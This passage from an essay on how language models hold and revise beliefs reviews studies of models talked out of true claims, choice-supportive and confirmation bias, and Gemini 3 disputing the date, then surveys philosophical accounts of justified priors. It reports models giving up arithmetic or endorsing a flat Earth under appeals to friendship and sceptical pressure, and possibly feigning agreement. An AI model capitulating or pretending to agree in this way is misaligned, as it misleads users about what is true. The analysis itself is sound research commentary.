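None of this included evidence against the particular statement. The researchers ran five fresh conversations for each model and statement. They counted a model as withdrawing if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only expressed some uncertainty or discussed the claim as a hypothesis.

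They found a way to make every model withdraw the statement. The models of October 2025 usually gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to persuade all eight. Some of the newer models rejected those appeals and pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to create. These models gave way later, in response to the sceptical arguments and the criticism of how they argued. Typically, a newer model first conceded a general point about its own knowledge, then accepted that the point applied to the statement, and finally withdrew it.

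The study did not measure probabilities, but the log-odds equation gives a rough idea of the size of the error. A model that started at 0.9999 and fell below even odds on the eighth turn would have treated each message as favouring the false claim by about 3 to 1. For an appeal to friendship, the ratio should be 1 to 1, because it is not evidence either way. A sceptical argument is a harder case, because doubts about a model's training are a reason for it to be less confident in everything it has learned. But those doubts apply equally to the claim that the Earth is flat, so at most they support suspending judgment. The paper's main results do not distinguish models that suspended judgment from those that endorsed the falsehood, although endorsing it is a much worse error.

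No model kept the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 while admitting that it could not refute the sceptic's argument, although that was the obvious response. According to the paper, the models kept the belief as long as they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they had none left. They treated it as a claim to defend in debate, even though it is much better supported than any premise in the sceptic's argument.

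A model failed this test if it withdrew in even one of five runs, so a model that withdraws in one conversation out of five would have a 67% chance of failing, if the runs were independent. The researchers also kept developing new strategies for models that resisted the earlier ones, so the results cannot show how often a model would withdraw in ordinary use. The paper is also unclear about whether conversations always ran for 20 turns or stopped as soon as the model withdrew, since it describes both.

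Two missing comparisons limit the conclusion about core beliefs. The researchers did not put people through the same conversations, so the expectation that people would hold firm comes from other research. They also did not test a statement that few other beliefs depend on. If a model gave up a minor fact after one turn and arithmetic after fifteen, it would have held arithmetic more firmly, even though it eventually gave up both. The capital of Spain is the least central of the five statements, but the researchers chose it because it is connected to many other facts, not as a control.

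Some models may also have been pretending to agree. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described how ships and sunsets would work on a flat Earth, which is consistent with either a change of view or pretence. The scoring excluded answers that a model labelled as hypothetical, but could not exclude unlabelled pretence. Twenty turns with a user who wants agreement are good evidence of what that user wants to read next. A model could learn this from the conversation, as Llama did from a psychopath's answers, without changing how it would answer the same question in a new conversation.

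### Contrary advice and a visible answer

Models have the opposite fault too. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, and found that accurate evidence reliably raised their confidence but false evidence often failed to lower it. When GPT-3.5 was given false working for school mathematics problems, its stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. But this was confidence in the answer it gave after reading the evidence. If the false working led it to change its answer, high confidence would not show that it had kept its old one.

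Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, avoided this problem by tracking the model's confidence in its first answer throughout. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and they measured its confidence from the token probabilities. Before making a final choice, the model received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could set both its answers and its stated accuracy. They hid the model's first answer from it in half of the conditions and left it visible in the rest.

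Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When it received opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Psychologists call this tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it *choice-supportive bias*. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer gave it no new information about the city.

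Simple copying does not explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, Gemma rejected it 74.5% of the time. The effect also disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. If Gemma had treated the answer as evidence, another model's answer should have influenced it at least as much as its own.

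When it couldn't see that answer, the same model changed its mind much too easily. A Bayesian choosing between two options should switch after an adviser disagrees only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the Bayesian's own confidence. The table compares this rule with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time. The last column gives the odds that the advice would have needed to justify switching at that confidence.

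| Adviser's stated accuracy | Correct odds for the advice | Should switch below | Gemma switched below | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | about 3 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | about 12 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.96 | about 24 to 1 |

The top row shows the clearest error, since the prompt explained that 50% accuracy was no better than chance. Averaged over all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. A general tendency to agree with others would have caused overreaction to both. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings may have made models give too much weight to disagreement, but they did not test this. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, and both it and o1-preview were more likely to keep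 an answer when it was visible.

The same model can therefore stick to its answer or change it easily on the same question, depending on whether its earlier answer is in the context. In an ordinary conversation the earlier answer is visible, so both tendencies operate at once and partly cancel. When Gemma's earlier answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the model was only slightly overconfident on average, because two opposite errors largely offset each other. They could easily fail to do so on a different task.

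### Tests that cannot fail

A default can also survive because the model never looks for evidence against it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10 and 12 and be told that they fit. But those numbers fit both rules, so even a hundred answers like that wouldn't change the odds between them. Trying 1, 2 and 3 would refute the suspicion, because those numbers fit the hidden rule but not the suspected one.

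This preference for tests that agree with one's guess is a form of *confirmation bias*. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 tests that conflicted with their current guess for every test that agreed with it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 80 games of this kind, with varied rules and up to 45 turns per game. All eleven proposed more tests that agreed with their guess than conflicted with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratios of conflicting to agreeing tests, 0.66, and found the rule in 73% of games. Qwen3-8B without reasoning found it in 6%. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

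The correlation does not show that confirmation bias caused the failures. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% when reasoning was turned on, even though it became more biased, with its ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.14. Testing examples that fit a guess can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower, because some of those examples will break the rule. But Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which this strategy works badly.

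Changing how the models test their guesses gives better evidence. The researchers borrowed two instructions from studies of people, which were to try a set of numbers opposite to the last in some respect and to look for two complementary rules instead of one. With these instructions, average success rose from 42% to 56% among the models that reason before answering. Among the models that did not reason, looking for two rules lowered the average from 19% to 13%. The researchers also trained models to test their guesses in this way without being told to, and the improvement carried over to a different discovery task. This kind of bias is therefore partly a habit in how a model looks for evidence, which training can change, and a model can have it even if it weighs each piece of evidence correctly.

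### A model that would not accept the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, as Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it disputed this. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet access. It accused Karpathy of trickery and rejected his attempts to prove the date. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reported that the model accepted the date and apologised after a single web search.

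The reports all describe one user's experience, but the case shows why more evidence sometimes fails to move a firm prior. The five items that overturned a prior of 0.99 had to be independent. Suppose Gemini 3 gave 2024 a probability of 0.99, and a one-in-three chance that, if it were still 2024, this user would fake everything he showed it. His evidence could then favour 2025 by at most 3 to 1, because the same trick would explain every item. However much he added, the odds on 2024 would fall from 99 to 1 to no lower than 33 to 1. A search that the model ran itself was much harder to explain as his trick.

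The main mistake was therefore the model's prior about the date, not its distrust of the user, since the same distrust would have protected the models that agreed the Earth was flat. People use a model only after its training data end, often for a year or more, so the prior of a model with data through 2024 should be that the present is later than 2024. Text from 2024 treats 2024 as the present, and a model that does the same will be wrong about the date for most of the time it is in use.

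Another user found a milder form of the same default. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events. In a summary of its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025, and so carried on editing without changing its assumption about the date. In a forum discussion of this behaviour, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, one commenter guessed that it was a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation, since attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation, but nobody there tested this.

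By January 2026 Gemini 3 could say correctly which year came next, but other models still got it wrong at first. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both began by saying no when asked whether 2027 was next year. Claude then correctly gave the current date as 15 January 2026, noticed the contradiction and changed its answer. ChatGPT also corrected itself. Claude had the right date available from the start, but its opening "no" did not take it into account. The default determined the first word of the reply, but a sentence of explicit reasoning was enough to overturn it.

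## Accounts on which some beliefs need no argument

The models that gave up 2 + 2 = 4 when they ran out of rebuttals treated a belief as acceptable only while they could defend it by argument. Many philosophers reject this standard and hold that some beliefs or ways of reasoning are acceptable without argument, though they disagree about which ones and why.

### First principles

Aristotle observed in *Posterior Analytics* that whatever we learn by argument, we learn from something we already know. This raises the question of how we know the premises we start from. Two schools of his time assumed that we can know something only by *demonstration*, which means deducing it from known premises. One school concluded that nobody knows anything, because each premise needs its own demonstration, and any chain of demonstrations that stops must end at a premise that is undemonstrated and therefore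 unknown. The other thought that demonstration could establish everything, because demonstrations could be circular.

Aristotle rejected both conclusions. He argued that premises have to be better known than what they prove, so in a circular argument each claim would have to be both better and less well known than the others. A circular argument also shows only that A is true if A is true, which holds for any claim. He concluded that people know the starting points of demonstration in some other way.

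He described this other way at the end of the book. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience the mind comes to grasp something general. He compared the process to a fleeing army that re-forms as one soldier after another makes a stand. The Greek word for this grasp is *nous*, often translated as "intuition". The mind therefore reaches first principles through experience without deducing them from it.

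It is hard to tell a real grasp of a principle from a strong impression that it is true. Aristotle admitted in an earlier chapter of the *Posterior Analytics* that it is not easy to know whether one's knowledge rests on the right principles. A defender can reply that people see without first proving that their eyes work. That is a fair reply to a sceptic, but it gives two people who claim to grasp incompatible principles no way to decide between them.

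The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, gave a longer list of principles and defended them differently. He counted among his principles of common sense that the things we distinctly perceive exist, that the things we distinctly remember happened, and that the future will probably resemble the past in similar circumstances. Sceptics had demanded an argument for trusting perception. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid asked why we should trust reason more than perception, since both faculties "came both out of the same shop". If one is faulty, we have no better ground for trusting the other, so a sceptic who distrusts perception should also distrust the reasoning that led to this distrust.

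Kant complained that appealing to common sense means appealing to the opinion of the crowd, which has often been wrong. Reid could answer that he did not accept every popular opinion as a principle. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he listed marks of a genuine one. People of all nations and periods share it, they hold it too early in life to have learned it from teachers, denying it seems absurd, and those who deny it still rely on it in practice. These marks would exclude a local prejudice but not an error that all human beings are born with.

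### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last eighteen months of his life, focuses on what people do with such beliefs rather than how they know them. In sections 341 to 343, he writes that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like the hinges on which a door turns. He thinks that leaving certain things undoubted is part of investigating, and rejects the explanation that we settle for assumptions because we cannot investigate everything. On that explanation, hinges would be a compromise that someone with unlimited time could avoid.

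In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a historian checks particular stories about Napoleon but not whether every report of him rests on forgery or deception. If the historian doubted all the reports at once, no document could settle any question about Napoleon, so the doubt would not make the historian more careful. Similarly, a person doing a calculation on paper may doubt the result but does not wonder whether the figures are changing by themselves.

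This shows that an inquiry needs fixed points, but not that they are true or rational to hold, since an inquiry with a false hinge might proceed just as smoothly. Philosophers answer this objection differently, partly because they disagree about what kind of attitude a hinge is.

In *Scepticism and Epistemic Angst, Redux*, Duncan Pritchard defends the view that hinges are not beliefs. He is responding to a sceptic who argues that if you know you are sitting in a chair, you can deduce, and so come to know, that you are not a bodiless brain dreaming of chairs. But you cannot know that, the sceptic says, so you do not know that you are sitting in a chair. The sceptic assumes that deduction can produce a belief that you are not such a brain. On Pritchard's view, your confidence that you are not radically deceived is not a belief that reasoning could produce or remove, so the principle about deduction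 doesn't apply to it and you can still know that you are sitting in a chair.

Danièle Moyal-Sharrock goes further and argues that hinges are certainties that show in action, rather than propositions. For example, someone sits down without checking that the chair is solid. A way of acting is neither true nor false, so it does not need a reason as a claim does, and the regress of reasons stops there.

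Critics object that people can doubt a hinge. A student who has just read Descartes may sincerely wonder whether the external world exists, and it seems odd that she could doubt that it exists but could not believe that it does. Defenders can reply that she still sits down on her chair, so her doubt does not affect what she relies on, but someone with a slight and genuine doubt would sit down too. Another objection is that if hinges are beyond the reach of reasons, nobody could criticise a person for having a mad one.

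### Trust without evidence

In "Warrant for Nothing", the first half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), Crispin Wright tries to avoid this drawback by arguing that it can be rational to accept a hinge. He starts from a gap in the sceptic's argument. The sceptic picks a *cornerstone*, a proposition that people must have warrant for if they are to claim warrant for a whole region of beliefs, and shows that nobody can get evidence for it. The sceptic needs to conclude that nobody has any warrant for it, but that follows only if evidence is the only kind of warrant. Wright proposes another kind, which he calls *entitlement*.

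Suppose someone counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. The count is reliable only if their eyesight and memory were working and no books appeared or vanished during the count, and they have checked none of this. They could have their eyesight tested, but they would then have to rely on it to read the optician's report. Every check has unchecked presuppositions of its own. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry cannot require checking them all, because then nobody could finish an inquiry.

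He calls *P* a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting *P* in advance would commit someone to doubting that the inquiry is meaningful or competent. Where the inquiry is worth attempting, people are entitled to *P* if it also meets two conditions:

1. They have no sufficient reason to believe that *P* is untrue.
2. Any attempt to justify *P* would rest on further presuppositions no more secure than *P*, and so on without end.

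The second condition is meant to exclude prejudices. Wright imagines someone who predicts horse races by rolling dice for each runner. This project presupposes that the dice are a good guide, but the predictor is not entitled to assume this, because anyone can test it by comparing the predictions with the results. The presuppositions of that comparison are more secure than the assumption about the dice.

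Entitlement has to cover more than acting as if *P* were true. Wright illustrates the difference with a starving Robinson Crusoe, who finds nothing to eat on his island but a strange fruit. Eating it is his best option whether or not it is safe, so he can reasonably eat it while expecting the worst. But a woman who looks out of the window cannot reasonably conclude that it is snowing while she is undecided about whether her eyes work. Wright therefore describes entitlement as a right to *trust*, an attitude that excludes doubt but needs little or no evidence.

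This weakness may spread from a presupposition to the conclusions that depend on it. If Wright merely trusts that he counted properly, perhaps he merely trusts that there are 26 books. Wright calls this "leaching". On a common principle, a conclusion is no better supported than its weakest presupposition. He suggests instead considering only the presuppositions that there is some specific reason to doubt. This fits how people normally assess a count. They trust it less if the person counting was drunk, but not because books might vanish.

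Wright also admits that the two conditions do not cover everything a sceptic might attack. They can support trust that one's eyes are working now, but not the claim that there is a material world. Nobody knows how to begin checking that claim, so the problem of an endless series of checks does not arise.

Wright gives a separate argument for induction. We cannot avoid making decisions, and to decide what to do we need some idea of what would happen if we did it, which requires regularities in nature. He concludes that we are entitled to trust that nature has regularities, and we know no better way than induction to find them. But this entitlement does not establish which regularities nature has. Wright notes this problem for a related defence of induction by Hans Reichenbach, which gives no guidance on whether to describe the emeralds as green or as grue. Wright's own argument seems to have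 the same gap.

### Rules that cannot all be premises

Even someone with perfectly secure premises needs a way of getting from them to a conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) why this cannot always be a further premise. The Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

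The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. They could go on forever, because each addition is one more statement to reason from. At some point the Tortoise has to draw the conclusion, which is an act and not the acceptance of another statement.

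In his half of *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson), Paul Boghossian asks what makes a step in reasoning legitimate. In his example, a man knows that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing there today. He is following *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "*q*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*".

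A rule can fail to justify a belief even if it never leads from truth to falsehood. Fermat's last theorem says that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* never equals *zⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Someone who simply drew this conclusion about any such numbers he met would always be right. But he would have no justification unless he knew of a proof or had checked the numbers.

Boghossian argues that some inferences must be *blind*, meaning that they justify a conclusion even though the reasoner cannot defend them. He rejects the natural further requirement that the reasoner be able to see that the rule is valid, because he thinks it is circular. Suppose the concert-goer knows that all inferences by modus ponens are valid. To apply this knowledge, he has to reason that if an inference has this form, it is valid, that his inference has this form, and that it is therefore valid. This is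 itself modus ponens, so he already needs the ability that the requirement was supposed to explain.

Gilbert Harman holds that people may keep any belief or method they start with until it conflicts with the rest of their views. Boghossian replies that nobody can say what counts as a conflict without already relying on some logic. He thinks people may use a rule blindly if using it is part of having one of the concepts involved. On this view, nobody could have the concept *if* without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. We can't blame people for failing to justify the rule first, because until they used it they could not have had the thoughts a justification needs.

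As it stands, this would license too much. "Boche" is an old slur for Germans, and someone who uses it is willing to infer that a German is a boche and that a boche is cruel. Adopting a word cannot give anyone the right to conclude that Germans are cruel. Boghossian's solution is that a good concept leaves open whether anything falls under it. A physicist can understand "neutrino" and still doubt the theory, because she accepts only that *if* anything fits the theory, it is a neutrino. A concept is defective if it lacks this kind of condition but could have been given one. Boghossian works this out for scientific and invented terms, but it should exclude the slur as well. The concept *if* has no conditional version, because stating one would require the word "if". We may therefore use it, and a few other basic logical concepts, blindly without being at fault.

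The weak point in Boghossian's account is the claim that understanding a word requires following a particular rule. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee argued that modus ponens sometimes fails. Before the 1980 US election, it was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, the other Republican, John Anderson, would. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, but not that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Jimmy Carter was running second. McGee may have been wrong about modus ponens, but he certainly understood the word "if". Boghossian could limit his claim to conditionals that contain no further "if", which McGee's example does not affect.

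Other philosophers have attacked the approach more generally. Timothy Williamson challenges Boghossian's account of concepts in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, and Schechter and Enoch argue in *Meaning and Justification* that facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental source of our right to use modus ponens. Boghossian himself later wrote, in *What is inference?* (2012), that understanding inference correctly threatens to undermine this kind of account. However that dispute ends, Carroll's point still holds that the justification for basic rules cannot always be another premise.

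### Priors as premises

Subjective Bayesians hold that probability theory determines what follows from priors but not which priors to start with, just as logic determines what follows from premises but not which premises to accept. Colin Howson defended this view as a solution to Hume's problem in a 2000 book, and *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) reconstructs his argument.

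The rule that does the work is *conditionalisation*. On learning *E*, a person should give every claim *A* the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that *E* was true:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E).$$

If a person thinks an even roll of a die has a one-in-three chance of being a six, then on learning that the roll was even, she should give a six a probability of one third. Her priors are the premises and her new probabilities are the conclusion. Howson accepted that, as in deduction, the conclusion is only as good as the premises. De Canson supports this with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that inquiry can only start from the beliefs a person already has. Only changes to those beliefs then need to be justified.

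De Canson nevertheless argues that the solution fails. Conditionalisation is a rule for staying as close to one's old opinions as the evidence permits. Following it is sensible if there is some reason to hold those opinions, but it is hard to see why anyone should preserve mere prejudices. Justifying the rule therefore requires justifying the priors, which Howson had hoped to avoid.

Howson's followers could retreat to a weaker rule, which forbids only the combination of holding a set of priors, learning *E* and then adopting probabilities that do not match. Someone who dislikes the result could then reject the priors. This is closer to deduction, where someone whose premises imply an absurdity may give up a premise instead of accepting the absurdity. De Canson points out that some of the most popular arguments for conditionalisation support only this weaker rule. But the rule does not determine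 what anyone should believe after seeing the evidence, which a solution to Hume's problem would have to do.

*Beliefs About the Unobserved* (de Canson, 2020) considers a more radical view, on which any coherent prior is as justified as any other. Critics object that this would allow someone who knows nothing about a coin to be 99% sure that it will land heads. De Canson replies that the critics judge a degree of belief by how well it serves the believer's aims, and that we could instead ask whether the person's means of inquiry, such as observation and reasoning, support it over other degrees of belief. For the unknown coin, they don't support any degree of belief over another, so 0.99 is no worse than 0.5. The same goes for the next slice of bread. The view therefore gives no reason to hold any particular coherent prior, and de Canson accepts that this amounts to scepticism about induction.

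### Rival starting points

If one belief needs no argument, an incompatible belief might not need one either. Bayesian arithmetic shows when this is a serious problem. Coins A and B from the earlier example land heads 80% and 20% of the time. Anna is 99% sure that a coin is A, while Ben is 99% sure that it is B. Ten flips give eight tails and two heads, which favours B by 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. Anna's probability for A falls to about 2%, so she agrees with Ben, and it matters little that neither could justify their starting point.

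Suppose instead that Anna is 99% sure that all emeralds are green and Ben is 99% sure that they are all grue. Every observation of an emerald so far was equally probable on both hypotheses, so even a million such observations would leave Anna and Ben as far apart as they began. On Howson's account, both would have reasoned perfectly.

Wittgenstein faced the same difficulty near the end of *On Certainty*. He imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and wrote that once we run out of reasons to give them, we turn to persuasion. A defender of hinges can reply that real opponents usually share most of their hinges, which gives them something to argue from. When they don't, this account explains why the argument stalls but gives no way to decide who is right.

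Wright's conditions exclude more, but only where an independent check exists. He considers a supposed faculty of intuition about what is possible, whose verdicts nobody can compare with the facts. He allows that we may turn out to be entitled to trust such a faculty, though we would not be entitled to accept a particular theory of what it detects. Someone with a rival faculty and opposite verdicts could meet the same two conditions. Wright says that if the dice method and the evidence against it were equally secure, we would have to suspend judgment. By that reasoning, both sides would lose their entitlement here. An imaginary rival presumably does not have this effect, because otherwise nobody would be entitled to anything.

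Boghossian's account leaves the least room for rivals. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", whose rules allow anyone to infer any statement from any other. Boghossian argues that nobody could have this concept, because a person who followed its rules would no longer be recognisably reasoning. But he keeps rivals out by exempting only a handful of logical rules from the need for argument, and none of them determines whether the next emerald will be green. Reid's principles cover such expectations, and his criteria for a genuine principle count against grue, which hardly anyone has ever believed in. However, they count against it only for creatures with human habits, which a machine need not share.

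### What a model's default would have to show

Each account sets different conditions for a default to stand without an argument, and experiments can examine some of them.

| Account | What the default would need | What a test could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | To be a true principle, grasped through experience of many cases | Whether it is true, and whether varied examples produced it |
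| Reid | To be common to nearly all thinkers, independent of teaching and unavoidable in practice | Whether it appears in models from different developers, and before post-training |
| Wittgenstein | To be something other beliefs depend on, and to show in action | What else changes when researchers change it |
| Wright | To be a presupposition of inquiry that nobody has reason to doubt and nothing more secure can check | Whether a better check exists |
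| Boghossian | To be a rule that is part of having a sound concept | Whether a model that loses the rule also loses the concept |
| Howson | To fit coherently with the model's other probabilities | Whether those probabilities are coherent, and whether they change as conditionalisation requires |

Most of these conditions exclude the preference for 17 at once. Different models favour different numbers, and no inquiry depends on the choice.

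Reid's point about the shop applies to the models that gave up arithmetic. They learned to assess the sceptic's argument in the same training that taught them their facts, so doubts about that training are no reason to keep the reasoning and abandon the facts. But agreement between models is weaker support than the agreement between nations that Reid cites, because developers train on much of the same text.

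A default can also be very firm without being a hinge. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* distinguishes how certain a belief is from how much else depends on it. The extreme case of dependence is a belief that helps determine what counts as evidence. By contrast, a model might be almost certain of the date of a minor battle but be able to revise it without changing any other belief. To find hinges, researchers would have to change one belief and record which others change with it. The paper cites a study by Kim and Thorne in which models facing a contradiction sometimes protected central claims but often treated all claims as equally open to revision. If Moyal-Sharrock is right, what a model does matters more than what it concedes. A researcher could ask a model that has just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 to add up a restaurant bill. If it still adds correctly, it has kept its certainty about arithmetic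 in practice.

Wright's conditions exclude Gemini 3's assumption that the year was still 2024, because a web search could check it. A model's reliance on its own reading of the prompt fits them better, because any check would return more text that the model would have to read in the same way. But researchers can compare the model's reading with the prompt, and so test a presupposition that the model can't test itself, whereas no one outside humanity can do this for us. A default might therefore meet Wright's conditions if only the model's own checks count, but fail them if researchers' checks count too.

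Boghossian's condition applies to few defaults, because most are answers rather than rules of inference. His argument also relies on the idea of blame, and it is unclear whether a model can deserve blame. It would be more natural to blame a developer who could have tested a default and did not.

Howson's account places the fewest restrictions on a default's content, since it allows any coherent prior. But it has precise rules for updating that prior, and models have often broken them. Gemma 3 12B overreacted to opposing advice, and several earlier models' predictions drifted when they read their own continuations. Newer models may do better. Even if a model's priors need no defence, Howson's comparison with logic does not justify its conclusions when it updates improperly.

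## Accounts on which a prior must earn its standing

Coherence could not settle the dispute between Anna, who was sure that all emeralds are green, and Ben, who was sure that they are all grue. Some philosophers hold that a prior or a way of reasoning deserves trust only if it tends to lead to the truth, or at least does no worse than the alternatives.

### Reliable processes

*Reliabilism*, in the best-known version, set out by the philosopher Alvin Goldman in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. For example, someone who recognises a friend's face usually cannot explain how she did it, but on this account her belief is justified because recognising faces usually gives the right answer.

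Goldman's reliabilism stops the regress of reasons, because a reliable process can justify a belief without support from any further belief. A prior can therefore be unjustified in the sense used so far and still be justified in Goldman's sense.

It is hard to say which process produced a belief. Suppose someone glimpses a large bird at dusk and takes it for a heron. She has used her eyesight, which is very reliable, but she has also identified a distant bird in poor light, which is much less reliable. If the process is described so narrowly that it covers only this belief about this bird on this evening, it is right either always or never. Goldman's account can't be used to judge whether her belief is justified until someone chooses a description, and critics call this the *generality problem*.

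The same problem arises when a model answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It is predicting a token, answering a factual question and naming a European capital, and it may have a different success rate at each. A tester can sensibly choose the kind of question for which people intend to rely on the model, but the result then depends on the intended use as well as on the model.

Reliabilism also makes justification depend on a believer's surroundings. Suppose two people have the same experiences and the same trust in their senses, but one lives in the ordinary world and the other in a world where a demon makes all appearances misleading. The second person's beliefs are mostly false, so reliabilism seems to count them as unjustified, although she has reasoned as well as the first. Some reliabilists reply that her beliefs are unjustified but excusable. Others judge a process by how it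 performs in normal conditions, where no demon interferes.

### Scoring a prior for reliability

Goldman's account covers beliefs, which are true or false, but a probability of 0.9 is neither. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* extends reliabilism to priors by measuring how close a probability is to the truth. One common measure gives a probability *c* the score 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *c*² if it is false. A prior's *reliability* is its average score across all situations relevantly similar to the holder's, and the prior is justified only if this average is high enough.

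If the claim is true in a fraction *f* of those situations, the reliability of the prior *c* is

$$R(c) = f\,[1-(1-c)^2] + (1-f)\,[1-c^2] = 1 - f(1-f) - (c-f)^2.$$

The last term shows that the best prior is *c* = *f*. Beddor proves more generally that, for a family of accuracy measures, the most reliable prior spreads its probability evenly over the relevantly similar situations and gives none to others.

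We can test the proposal on Gemini 3's assumption that the year was still 2024. Suppose one in five of a model's conversations with users takes place in 2024 and the rest later. Suppose also that nine in ten of the most recent texts in its training data treat 2024 as the present. The table shows how reliable three priors for "the year is 2024" are if the relevant situations are the conversations, and how reliable they are if the relevant situations are the texts.

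| Prior for 2024 | Conversations with users (*f* = 0.2) | Recent training texts (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The prior of 0.99 is the worst of the three for one group and the best for the other. Beddor leaves open which situations count, mentioning both those close to the actual one and those normal for the believer's faculties. These may differ little for a person, but a model is trained in one setting and used in another. Conversations with users seem the better choice, since that is where anyone relies on the prior. But the scoring method doesn't require that choice, so it still faces the generality problem, now about situations instead of processes.

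Beddor conjectures that a score is high enough if it is the highest the agent is able to reach on the topic. This is lenient towards agents who cannot help having a bad prior. A model with fixed weights cannot start a conversation with a different prior, so every prior it has would pass. If retraining counts as something the model is "able" to do, the required score depends on its developers' skill.

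The proposal favours Anna's prior over Ben's because, in a world like ours, most unobserved emeralds are green, which makes her prior far more reliable. But neither of them can check this by looking at the unobserved emeralds. Schurz (2021), in *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, objects that people can see only a method's past record, and that concluding from the record that the method is reliable is itself an inductive inference. In a world where induction usually fails, the same standard would favour the opposite method. A reliabilist can accept all this, since reliabilism allows people to be justified without being able to show it, but the view doesn't help someone decide which prior to adopt.

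Scoring a probability is more complicated when it is based on evidence. Suppose it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and a look out of the window gives the right impression 90% of the time. Someone who starts at 0.5 and sees rain should move to 0.9. But averaged over all the situations, a fixed probability of 0.9 scores 0.59, while a fixed 0.5 scores 0.75. Beddor therefore scores the rule that produced the new probability. Following the window, with 0.9 for rain when it looks rainy and 0.1 when it does not, averages 0.91, compared with 0.75 for ignoring the window and staying at 0.5.

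Beddor's account explains a case that is awkward for Goldman. A gallery visitor sees a blue sculpture, and the curator tells him that it is white and lit by hidden blue lamps. He ignores her and still believes it is blue. She is wrong and his eyesight is excellent, so a reliable process produced his belief, but it hardly seems justified any longer. According to Beddor, his fault is that he did not update on what she told him.

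If the evidence is true and the learner knows what it has learned, the most reliable rule available is to conditionalise the most reliable prior, which may not be the learner's own. On Howson's account, a person who conditionalises from an absurd prior reasons perfectly, while Beddor would count the result as unreliable. To apply Beddor's account to a model, researchers would need to score its probabilities over a fair sample of the situations in which people use it, both before and after it reads relevant evidence. Existing calibration results provide some of this information.

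### Induction in defence of induction

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. On Monday it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right on Monday. She repeats this every day, and by Saturday she has a week of readings she counts as accurate, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is in fact reliable, every step of her reasoning uses a reliable process, so her reasoning seems justified under reliabilism. Beddor answers that the readings are all she has learned, so her confidence in the gauge can rise only as far as the readings alone support. They hardly support it, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have given the same readings.

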